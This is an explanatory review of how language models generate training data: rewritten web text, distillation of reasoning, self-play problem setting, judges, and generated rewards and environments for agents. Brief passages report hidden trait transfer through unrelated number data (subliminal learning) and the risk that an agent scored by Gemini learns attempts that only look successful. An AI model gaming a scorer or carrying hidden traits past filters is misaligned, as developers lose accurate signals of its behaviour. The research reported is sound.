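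*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that web text also helped the later phi-1.5. On one coding test, a version trained only on filtered web data scored 17.2%, one trained without web data scored 34.1%, and one trained on both kinds of data scored 41.4%.

### How much to mix in

Kang and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of these methods, training over 1,000 models with between 100 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Mistral-7B rewrote web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters from keywords. The researchers measured each model's loss on text from 14 varied sources and on Wikipedia articles.

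| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster, and worse for larger models |
| One third rewritten, two thirds web | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| Textbooks only | Clearly higher loss |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens, with a lead that shrinks in larger models |

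In a finer search, the best share of pages rewritten as clear prose was about 30%, below the 50% that Maini and colleagues had used. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often under 5% at small scales and rose at larger ones, but generally stayed below the best share for rewritten pages.

Mixing generated text with web text probably works because each lacks something. Generated text has a slightly narrower vocabulary, and models did badly on items that were common in the test but rare in their training data, including blank lines and Danish words. Web text matched the test most closely but wasn't the best training material by itself, so clarity must also matter.

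A larger teacher model didn't always write better training text. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 wrote more useful text than the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version did no better than the 8-billion one, and its clear-prose rewrites were consistently worse for training. A teacher evidently needs enough skill to understand the page it is rewriting, and additional knowledge adds little. Maini and colleagues had been more optimistic about very small teachers, reporting good results with 1.8 billion parameters.

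The 5- to 10-fold speed-up probably overstates what a leading developer would gain, because Kang and colleagues compared rewritten pages with unfiltered web text. Rewriting helps partly by cleaning up messy pages, and good filtering also does some of that. The two gains may overlap, so a developer who already filters well shouldn't expect them to multiply together.

Kang and colleagues also measured mostly loss, which may understate the benefits of textbooks, since these could show up more in problem solving than in predicting ordinary prose. They note that Microsoft claimed such a benefit for reasoning in its report on Phi-4, a later model, while acknowledging that the model had weaker factual knowledge and made up more facts.

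In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), Du, Wu and colleagues recommend keeping generated data below 20% and say that larger models tolerate more of it. They fine-tuned models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on unfiltered examples that the same models had written, so their limit wouldn't apply to pretraining on rewritten pages. Their figures are also unreliable. They report both 19.3% and 23.8% for what appears to be the same experiment on word problems, and the safe share for the largest model is about 16% by their formula but 27% in their text. Their claim about size depends on measuring each model's drop in score relative to its starting score. In percentage points, the largest model's score fell more (4.5) than the smallest's (3.1).

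Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found evidence that generated text becomes less useful as models grow. They recommend testing this on models with more than 100 billion parameters, so 30% is a reasonable starting point for such models but not an established optimum.

### Learning to reason from written solutions

When distillation became popular in 2023, it looked like a poor way to transfer ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. They picked up its style and became better at following instructions, but improved much less in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these weaknesses, presumably because the imitations sounded confident and well organized. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by pretraining a powerful model, since competitors couldn't copy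 the model's abilities from its outputs.

Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek got a very different result. It used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to produce DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before answering. It then trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on R1's outputs. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the smaller Qwen models were trained on about 800,000 selected samples, without reinforcement learning.

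*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that even the 1.5-billion-parameter student beat ordinary models on mathematics tests. It scored 28.9% on one reasoning test, while the students with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 72.6%. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to small models, but this worked less well than training them on R1's solutions.

The advantage over reinforcement learning makes sense, because a small model rarely solves a hard problem by itself and so earns few rewards. A written solution gives it something to learn at every step, including how to check a result and what to do when an approach fails. The large model has already done the trial and error, but distillation can't replace reinforcement learning altogether, because the first model that can solve the problems has to be trained another way.

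Several differences could explain why models trained on R1's outputs learned to solve problems when models trained on ChatGPT's mostly hadn't. R1's outputs contain long reasoning, whereas a typical chatbot answer in 2023 gave a conclusion and a short explanation. A model trained only on conclusions can copy their style without learning how to reach them. DeepSeek's samples were also selected and aimed largely at reasoning, and the models trained on them were better from the start because they had been pretrained on more and better data than the first LLaMA.

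The 2023 paper provides a way to reconcile the results. According to the paper, if two groups have equally capable pretrained models, one group can easily copy the behavior of the other's model. Working through a problem step by step and checking the result is also behavior. A model that already learned the necessary mathematics in pretraining may mainly need to learn to work this way, which it can do from examples. If so, distillation should work much less well for facts that the student model never learned in pretraining.

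Companies now treat such outputs as worth protecting. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That is 20 times the number of samples in the R1 experiment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) and Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune both present this as Anthropic's allegation.

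Anthropic also says distillation is a widely used and legitimate method when laboratories apply it to their own models. It objects to competitors distilling its models in violation of its terms. If the account is accurate, three companies thought Claude's answers were valuable enough to go to considerable trouble to get them. The account doesn't establish how much those answers improved the companies' models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute.

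### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up traits from its teacher that nobody intended to pass on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a model that it was obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a second model on the numbers, with no mention of cats in the training data. When asked about its favorite animal, the second model sometimes chose cats, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

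The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. A likely reason is that their parameters then have similar functions, so adjustments that make the student's numbers more like the teacher's can also move its other preferences toward the teacher's. In a student with a different origin, the same numbers would lead to different adjustments. R1's Qwen students should therefore be fairly safe from this kind of transfer. The risk is greater when a company uses one version of a model to write training data for the next and both come from the same pretrained model. Filtering the data for suspicious words wouldn't help, because it contains none.

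Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in an open Qwen model. Other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. If so, developers who adjust all the parameters have less to worry about. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper studies open models and can't confirm that LoRA explains the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

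## Language models as setters of problems with checkable answers

Much of the trouble with generated text is not knowing which parts are right, but a program can check the answers to some problems. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, and a computer can run code and compare the result with the expected one. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in ten tries, then in 16 independent tries it will produce at least one correct solution 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16), and the checker will identify it. Another model can then be trained only on the accepted solutions, which are correct even though the first model gets nine out of ten attempts wrong.

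The objection that a model can't learn from its own output mostly doesn't apply here, because the checker adds information by selecting among the model's answers. But people have written a limited number of good problems, and a problem stops being useful once the model always solves it. Developers have therefore started using models to set problems too. This is harder than it sounds, because checking an answer doesn't establish whether the question was worth asking.

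### Formal mathematics

Mathematicians have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. To train AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, Google DeepMind had a language model translate about a million informal problems into Lean, producing many millions of formal ones. A separate network, the prover, searched for proofs, and reinforcement learning trained it on those that Lean accepted. The translations didn't have to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement, and the prover can learn from proving or disproving it.

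At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days, while contestants get nine hours in total. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the original, so generating problems helped during the competition as well as before it.

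The original AlphaGeometry, from 2024, learned from problems generated by a program rather than a language model. The program drew random diagrams, and a symbolic engine worked out everything that followed from them by the rules of geometry. For each conclusion, the program identified which parts of the diagram the proof needed. Some proofs used points that the theorem's statement didn't mention, and a language model learned from these proofs to suggest extra points and lines, the creative step in many geometry proofs. After training on 100 million generated examples, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems, about as many as an average gold medalist.

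A symbolic generator guarantees that every example is correct, but someone has to build one for each subject, and few subjects have rules as complete as those of plane geometry. Translation works wherever people have written problems, and the results reflect what those people found interesting, but it still needs people to have written the first million problems.

### Self-play and the reward for a good problem

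Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to use no problems written by people. One language model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output, rejecting programs that fail. For example, the program might double each number in a list and sort the result, so that the input 3, 1 gives 2, 6. Hiding the program, the input or the output makes a problem. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks each answer.

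The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, which encourages useful problems. If r is the solver's success rate over several attempts, the reward is 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1. R-Zero, another self-play method from 2025, instead uses 1 − 2|r − ½|, minus a penalty for repeating earlier questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents both formulas.

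| Solver's success rate | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward when the solver succeeds just once, although they describe it as favoring moderate difficulty. In practice the two are close to each other, because the solver usually fails every attempt at a very hard problem, which then earns no reward. With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right with probability p earns an average reward of (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8, which is highest when p is about 26%.

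R-Zero's target of one half is better justified. Reinforcement learning compares successful attempts with failed ones, so a model learns little when nearly all its attempts have the same result. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the expected improvement from practicing a task has a lower bound set by the variance of the task's rewards. For a pass-or-fail task with success probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.01 when p is one in a hundred.

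Absolute Zero raised the average coding and mathematics scores of programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points in mathematics although it had practiced only on code. Models that other teams had trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice problems, because the models' initial programming ability came entirely from pretraining on human text.

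Zhao and colleagues concluded that larger models gain more from this kind of training. Later results are less clear. In a comparison that Yu and colleagues assembled of results on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, the smaller of two Qwen3 models gained more. Absolute Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 41.9 to 46.9 and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.9 to 52.8. R-Zero raised their averages to 48.2 and 53.7.

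### Why self-play stalls

R-Zero also does without Python. A challenger writes mathematics problems in ordinary language, and a solver that starts as a copy of the same model answers each one many times. The most common answer counts as correct. As with labels from a teacher model, voting corrects scattered mistakes but confirms a wrong answer that the solver gives more often than the right one.

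R-Zero has no real checker, so the success rate in its reward formula is only the rate at which the solver agrees with its own majority answer. The challenger therefore gets the highest reward for questions on which the solver is divided, and the majority answer is less trustworthy on those than on questions the solver answers consistently. The R-Zero team found that the majority answers became less accurate from round to round as the questions got harder. Chu and colleagues report that R-Zero's test scores peaked after two rounds and then declined.

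A working checker prevents false labels, but a model can still write trivial or repetitive questions. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that Absolute Zero's proposer tends toward trivial programs, such as one that returns its input unchanged. Harder questions can also be repetitive. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) give the example in *Learning What to Practice* of a challenger that lengthens a question by adding to its story without giving the solver a new constraint.

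Yu and colleagues' remedy, R-Few, adds a small amount of human guidance. They took 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web, or about 2,300 or 11,600 questions. They give the challenger up to five of these questions before it writes each new problem. They train the solver on both the human questions and the new problems, using only those it answers correctly between 30% and 70% of the time. With 5% of the human questions, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7, slightly above the 56.0 of a model trained on the whole collection. The 4-billion version reached 50.7, well below the 54.3 of the 4-billion model trained on the whole collection.

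Wei and colleagues instead use the solver's failures to guide the challenger. After each round, a second language model compares a failed attempt with one that matched the majority answer and describes the earliest mistake, such as applying an inequality without checking when it becomes an equality. The challenger then writes new questions aimed at the most frequent mistakes. The method also discards questions whose two leading answers received similar numbers of votes, which removes some of the doubtful labels. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4 on the same nine tests.

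The second model, the diagnostician, had 4 billion parameters and had already learned to follow instructions, so the solver had some outside help. Replacing the diagnostician with a model of 235 billion parameters raised the average only to 58.2, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from choosing better questions rather than from learning from the diagnostician.

Small differences between these methods deserve some suspicion. Both comparisons include SPICE, which draws its questions and answers from a large collection of documents. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Yu and colleagues list SPICE at 55.4 and Wei and colleagues at 53.9, each taking the figure from another paper. This 1.5-point gap for the same method and model is as large as many of the improvements in this literature.

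### Whether there is anything left to learn

In a position paper, Liu and colleagues argue that all these failures have one cause: the loop keeps producing data but adds nothing new that the model can learn. They measure this learnable content with epiplexity, which is low both for data that is too easy and for data that looks like noise to the learner.

Some researchers set three requirements for a self-play system. First, setting problems and checking answers must stay easier than solving the problems, and the proposer and judge must improve along with the solver. Second, the model must get more parameters or more reasoning time as the material becomes richer. Third, the system must look for outside information that suits its current ability, because a closed loop can only rearrange what the model learned in pretraining.

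Their experiments are small. Among Absolute Zero's three kinds of problem, they found that writing a program from examples offered much more to learn than predicting an output or finding an input. Stronger proposers generally wrote richer problems. But over repeated rounds of self-play, the measure swung widely instead of rising, and the solver got worse.

This is consistent with their diagnosis but doesn't prove it. They haven't built a system that meets all three requirements, so nobody knows whether meeting them would sustain improvement. They also admit that the measure is new and that learnable structure may be unrelated to the task. For example, a model could learn a great deal about the patterns in a proposer's problems without getting better at mathematics.

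### Tasks without a checker

No program can check a letter of condolence or a travel plan. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace the checker with a hint. A proposer writes a request and a short hint, and a second model answers the request without seeing the hint. The reward is

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | request) − log P(token | request, hint)],

where P is the probability that the answering model gives to each token and includes the tokens before it. If the hint makes the model's own first answer look much less likely, δ is large. The proposer therefore has to find requests that the model handles badly and hints that would change its mind. The model then answers again with the hint, and training makes it prefer the second answer to the first.

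A misleading hint can change a model's answer too. Huang and colleagues prove that the method works in a simplified setting, but the guarantee is only useful if the hinted answers are nearly always better. They train only on pairs from the lower half of the δ scores, partly because a hint with a high score may give away the answer. The average over seven scores rose only slightly, from 33.95 to 35.43 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model of the same size. Four of the seven scores come from one instruction-following test, marked in different ways.

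Chu and colleagues instead use a judge, a model that scores answers. A fixed judge limits progress, because once the solver's answers are all too good for the judge to tell apart, its scores no longer help the solver improve. Their method, J-Zero, therefore trains the judge as well. This training requires pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Having the judge pick the better answer would reinforce its biases, so J-Zero ranks answers by how they were produced. It ranks the solver's answer above the challenger's, since only the solver has been trained to answer. It also ranks an answer that the models assemble from solved parts of a task above one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

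Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. Its judgments matched the preference for the solver 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later. They matched the preference for assembled answers only 21.1% of the time in the first round, and more than half the time only from the fourth. So by Claude's judgments, most of the labels favoring assembled answers were wrong for the first three rounds, because the solver wasn't yet good enough at the parts of a task for dividing it to help. The method still worked, probably because the labels favoring the solver were reliable at that stage.

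J-Zero kept improving for all ten rounds the team ran. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with definite answers, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. When the judge was kept fixed instead of trained, the averages reached 52.7 and 16.4. Training the judge accounts for about 18% of the gain on tests with definite answers and about 40% of the gain on open-ended tasks.

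"Zero data" is a generous description of J-Zero, because its judge started as a publicly available 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a large collection of preferences. J-Zero shows that a good judge can be kept useful for longer, which is valuable, but not that a system can learn to judge quality from scratch.

### Pretraining on programs alone

These systems all start from a model trained on a large part of the web. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts from random parameters and uses no human text, images or problems for training.

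Two small transformers are trained together. The generator writes programs, and the learner predicts, one byte at a time, what the programs print. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that could in principle carry out any computation. Its language has eight basic instructions for moving along a strip of memory, adding or subtracting one, repeating a loop, and reading or printing a byte. It also has ten shortcuts for common combinations of these instructions. Every string of instructions runs without an error. Programs can read random bytes, so one program can produce many outputs.

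The hard part is again deciding which programs deserve a reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner predicts badly, but a program can achieve that by printing random bytes. They settled on a measure of whether an output continues what the learner has been learning. The reward is roughly

|g · Δ|,

where g is the direction in which the output would push the learner's parameters, and Δ is how far the parameters have moved since the halfway point of training so far. (The full formula also weights each parameter by the size of the steps the training program is taking.) An output that the learner has mastered hardly pushes at all, and noise pushes in directions unrelated to earlier progress, so both earn little.

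By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci numbers, powers of three, and quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these in 164 million randomly sampled programs, a number the generator would take more than 53,000 rounds to produce. Data from later versions of the generator also had steadily higher epiplexity, and new learners learned more from it. Liu and colleagues found no such steady rise in their self-play runs, so a reward based on learning may work better than one based on success rates, though the two systems are too different for a clean comparison.

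They then tested the learner on real data it had never trained on. These results come from averaging the predictions of four models with a million parameters each. Guessing every byte at random gives a loss of 8 bits per byte.

| Data | Loss after random programs (bits per byte) | Loss after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Small color images | 7.83 | 5.96 |
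| Speech, 8-bit | 3.93 | 2.27 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |

The learner knew no English, so it had to base its predictions about a passage on what it picked up from that passage. The difference between the columns is easy to see with DNA. The file uses only eight symbols, and a predictor that learns only this has a loss of 3 bits. Random programs taught the learner about that much, and self-play taught it to find some of the patterns.

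The learner also became capable of in-context learning. After enough examples in the prompt, it could reverse strings and look up pairs from a list almost perfectly. When given pairs of numbers with their sums, it copied earlier bytes at first, then became uncertain. It got the last four binary digits right after about four examples and started to get the rest right by eight. Models trained on random programs learned almost none of this. Training on artificial grammars, which resemble language in having phrases inside phrases, worked better than self-play for text and code but worse for images, music and speech.

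This is still very far from ordinary pretraining. In Gwern's illustrative figures, a model with a loss of about 5 bits per character still writes gibberish, while GPT-3's loss converts to roughly 0.6. The larger self-play models predict text better than the small ones in the table, but none had more than 25 million parameters.

Cowsik and colleagues also fitted scaling laws and found that loss fell with compute about as steeply as in ordinary training. For web text, their exponent was 0.123, compared with published values of 0.048 to 0.099. This doesn't mean that self-play would catch up, because the exponent describes how quickly the loss approaches its floor, and the floor is higher. They explain this by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla formula in two:

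L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

D_c is information about the particular world the data comes from, such as the spelling of "Tuesday", and D_u is structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting. Self-play can increase only D_u, so the penalty for missing D_c remains no matter how long training continues.

The more practical use of self-play would be as a warm-up. Cowsik and colleagues took a 24-million-parameter model from self-play and trained it on real data. It needed 320 million tokens of audio where a fresh model needed 496 million, and 421 million tokens of images where a fresh model needed 588 million. By the end of training, its advantage in loss had mostly disappeared. The comparison also leaves out the self-play budget of 34 billion tokens, nearly 200 times the number of audio tokens saved. The method would therefore only make sense where real data is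 scarce and computing is cheap, or where many later models could share the same starting point. Both conditions may well apply to large developers, but nobody has tried it at their scale.

They also used losses on web text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate, so real data had a small indirect influence. This probably doesn't explain results on music and speech.

### New ability or greater reliability

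Even with a perfect checker, reinforcement learning may only make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Several of them also worked on Absolute Zero, so they were not hostile to the method. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the pretrained models they came from when each had one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the pretrained models caught up and often solved more problems.

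Suppose a pretrained model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt. It scores 1% with one attempt per problem and 92% with 256. Now suppose that training makes it solve 70% of the problems every time and never solve the rest. It then scores 70% with either number of attempts, which makes it far more useful, but it can solve fewer of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was already in the pretrained model, and found that distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new reasoning.

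One reply is that many attempts allow lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were right, and found that reinforcement learning then helped even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They read some solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning among them, and they saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes the tests.

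Another reply is that the training they studied was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the pretrained model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on the tasks the pretrained model had handled worst. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least on tasks that pretraining barely covered.

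The self-play results are consistent with both views, partly because the starting point is hard to measure. Yu and colleagues report that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 72.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, before any self-play. Chu and colleagues report 87.0% for the same model. After R-Zero's training, the two teams report 90.6% and 92.3%, which are gains of 18 and 5 points. A pretrained model can lose many points by answering in the wrong format or failing to stop, so some of the apparent improvement in reasoning in these papers probably comes from the model learning to avoid those errors.

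The distinction between reliability and ability also breaks down on long tasks, because errors compound. On a hundred-step task, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 99% reduces the average number of attempts needed from an impractical number to about three. Yue and colleagues' result still matters because, if practice mostly refines what pretraining provides, self-play can't replace better pretraining.

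### Beyond mathematics and code

Practice on checkable problems also improves results on other tests, but by less. Wei and colleagues separate mathematics from general reasoning, which here means hard questions on subjects such as physics, law and economics. R-Zero raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average by 7.6 points and its general average by 4.1. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.4 and 3.0 points. The general questions still have definite answers, and some of the improvement may again come from answering in the expected form.

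There are signs that training on open-ended tasks can also improve mathematics. More than 70% of G-Zero's practice material consisted of advice, writing and other open-ended requests, and less than a fifth was mathematics or code. The Qwen3 model's average on two AIME competitions nevertheless rose from 8.8% to 11.8%. This is weak evidence, since the gain is less than one extra problem in every 30, but it fits the idea that working through a problem in an orderly way is useful in many subjects.

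The evidence on open-ended work conflicts. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero's mathematical practice made the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model worse at conversation, lowering its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot replies, from 8.9 to 8.0. Chu and colleagues report that the same method raised the same model's score from 12.9 to 18.4. The two teams also disagree about whether the model became better or worse at following instructions. Each team trained its own copy and tested it differently. AlpacaEval replies are graded by a language model, so even whether the score rises or falls may depend on which model does the grading.

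## Language models as makers of tasks for agents and robots

A language model can help train agents and robots by describing what a robot did in a recording, scoring what an agent does in a game, proposing tasks, or writing the code for a simulated world in which an agent practices. It can't train a robot's control program by writing textbooks, because that program takes in joint angles and puts out motor commands.

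### New descriptions for old recordings

Recording robots takes a lot of labor, because someone usually has to steer the robot through each recording. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (2022) presents DIAL, a method that uses a model that handles both images and text to add new instructions to existing recordings. For example, a recording labeled "pick up the can" might also show the robot lifting the can out of a bowl on the left. A robot trained on the fuller description could learn to connect "bowl" and "left" with its own movements.

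This is the safest use of a model here, because the movements really happened. The model can describe a movement wrongly, as any labeler can, but it can't add movements that nobody recorded, so it can't introduce physically impossible ones.

### A reward made from preferences

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a reward, and many tasks give one too rarely to be useful. If the only reward is for opening a locked door, the agent gets no reward for picking up the key. Most people would know that keys are useful, and a language model's output would reflect this.

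Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used this kind of knowledge to train an agent for NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon, collects objects and fights monsters. The game shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers collected messages from games played by an existing agent, showed pairs of them to Llama 2, and asked which was better, much as developers use AI feedback on chatbot replies. They then trained a small network to give each message a score r, so that

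P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

matched the model's choices. A message that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. A separate agent then played the game with these scores as its reward. Repeated messages earned less and less within a game, so the agent couldn't profit from one event forever. Llama 2 never chose a move or saw the screen.

The agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the game score. The agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while the other stayed alive longer and fought better. On two tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level, agents trained without Llama 2's preferences never succeeded. Klissarov and colleagues point out that the reward comes ahead of progress, since the agent earns something for opening a door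 before it has found anything behind it. In this respect the reward resembles the value functions that Sutton recommends.

On one of these tasks, larger versions of Llama 2 produced better agents, so scaling the language model helped even though the agents themselves read no prose. A game nobody has written about would be a harder test, though, because people have written a great deal about NetHack and the team had checked beforehand that the model knew the game.

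### How Eureka writes a reward

Motif needs a game that describes its own events in words. Most robot simulators don't, so researchers write the reward as a program, usually by trial and error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 89% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners called their own rewards sub-optimal. Their system has GPT-4 do the trial and error:

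1. GPT-4 receives a sentence describing the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what a reward could measure, such as the position of each fingertip.
2. It writes 16 reward programs. Each returns a total and the separate components that make it up.
3. The system trains a controller in simulation with each program that runs, then measures how well each controller does the task, using a score that people wrote.
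4. It takes the best program and summarizes its training in text, listing how each component and the task score changed over time.
5. GPT-4 reads the program and the summary and writes 16 new versions. It might change a constant, replace a formula or add a component.

The team did five runs of five rounds for each task, producing 400 candidate programs per task. The summary matters because the cause of a low score isn't clear from the score itself. For instance, if one component stayed constant throughout training, the controller learned nothing from it. Leaving out the component values reduced performance by 28.6% on average across one group of tasks. Two rounds of 16 programs also beat a single round of 32, so revision helped more than extra first attempts.

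The team tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because 83% is 24 of the 29 tasks, and they also say that Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 24. The training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka selected its programs using the same score that decided the comparison.

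In one published example, GPT-4's first reward program for turning an object in a robot hand gave more reward the farther the fingertips were from the object. A revision fixed this and added a penalty for spinning too fast, but the penalty as printed is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks as the object spins faster. GPT-4 evidently doesn't need to write a correct reward, because the simulator and the task score expose many of its mistakes. On a selection of tasks, starting Eureka from a human-written reward worked better than using either that reward or Eureka alone. The team suggests that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

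### Generating the tasks as well

In all these systems, people still chose the task. In a 2019 paper, Jeff Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would produce their own learning environments as part of a search for general intelligence. Early systems of this kind could vary only the features their designers had built in. POET, also from 2019, evolved obstacle courses together with the agents that crossed them, but it could only adjust the settings of a terrain generator.

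A language model that writes code doesn't have this restriction, since a program can describe any world that a computer can simulate. OMNI-EPIC (2024) has a model write environments as code and uses a model to judge which are interesting enough to keep. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that this judge stays fixed, so it can't adapt its idea of an interesting task to an agent that has learned a lot since training began.

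Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is an agent that acts in video games and other virtual worlds. Google's Gemini model proposes tasks for it and scores its attempts, so the agent can practice without a person writing a reward for each task. Scoring by a model is useful in a commercial game, whose code may offer no way to check whether the player has, say, built a shelter. But the score is only Gemini's estimate of what happened, so an agent could learn to produce attempts that merely look successful.

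### Practice worlds for software agents

Software agents call tools, such as a function that looks up an order, and a generated environment can imitate those tools in ordinary code, without simulating physics. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, both released in 2025, were trained partly on generated tool-use tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that agents stop improving once they exhaust a fixed collection of training environments, and cite reports that major laboratories were considering spending more than $1 billion a year on such environments.

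In SPADE, a single language model both writes the environments and learns to act in them. Each environment is a Python program with two functions. One starts an episode and returns the first observation, and the other takes an action and returns the new observation, a reward, and whether the episode is over. After writing an environment, the model also reads the code and writes a hint, which may explain a strategy but must not give the exact answer. The agent then attempts the task both with and without the hint, and the designer's reward is

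average score with the hint − average score without it.

A task earns zero reward if the agent always succeeds without the hint or if the task is impossible, because the hint doesn't help in either case. A task earns a high reward when the agent fails alone but succeeds with the hint, which suggests that the agent could soon learn to do the task alone. The hint raised the average score from 0 to 1 on one generated task and from 0.30 to 0.65 on another.

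The reward used in training was less distinctive than this formula, because the hint's effect had a weight of only 0.4. That part reached its maximum once the hint raised the agent's success rate by 15 percentage points. The other 0.6 was for tasks that the agent solved between 40% and 60% of the time, much like R-Zero's target of one half. So a task that the agent solves half the time alone and 65% of the time with the hint would earn the maximum reward of 1, while a task that it never solves alone but always solves with the hint would earn 0.4.

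The team trained three Qwen3 models. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 50.2 on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles before practicing on generated games, and 58.3 after. The same model reached 53.0 when trained instead on 400 environments built by people. For the two smaller models, SPADE beat the human-built environments by less than two points. About four fifths of the largest model's gain came from four sets of puzzles, which are closer to the generated games than the other tests are. Its scores on the two mathematics competitions rose by only about one point each.

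Letting the environments change seems to matter more than which model writes them. A fixed collection written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, raised the average only to 53.0. When the designer received no training and no record of earlier environments, the average fell to 40.5, well below the model's score before training. The designer also needed new outside documents for ideas. Without them, it once wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

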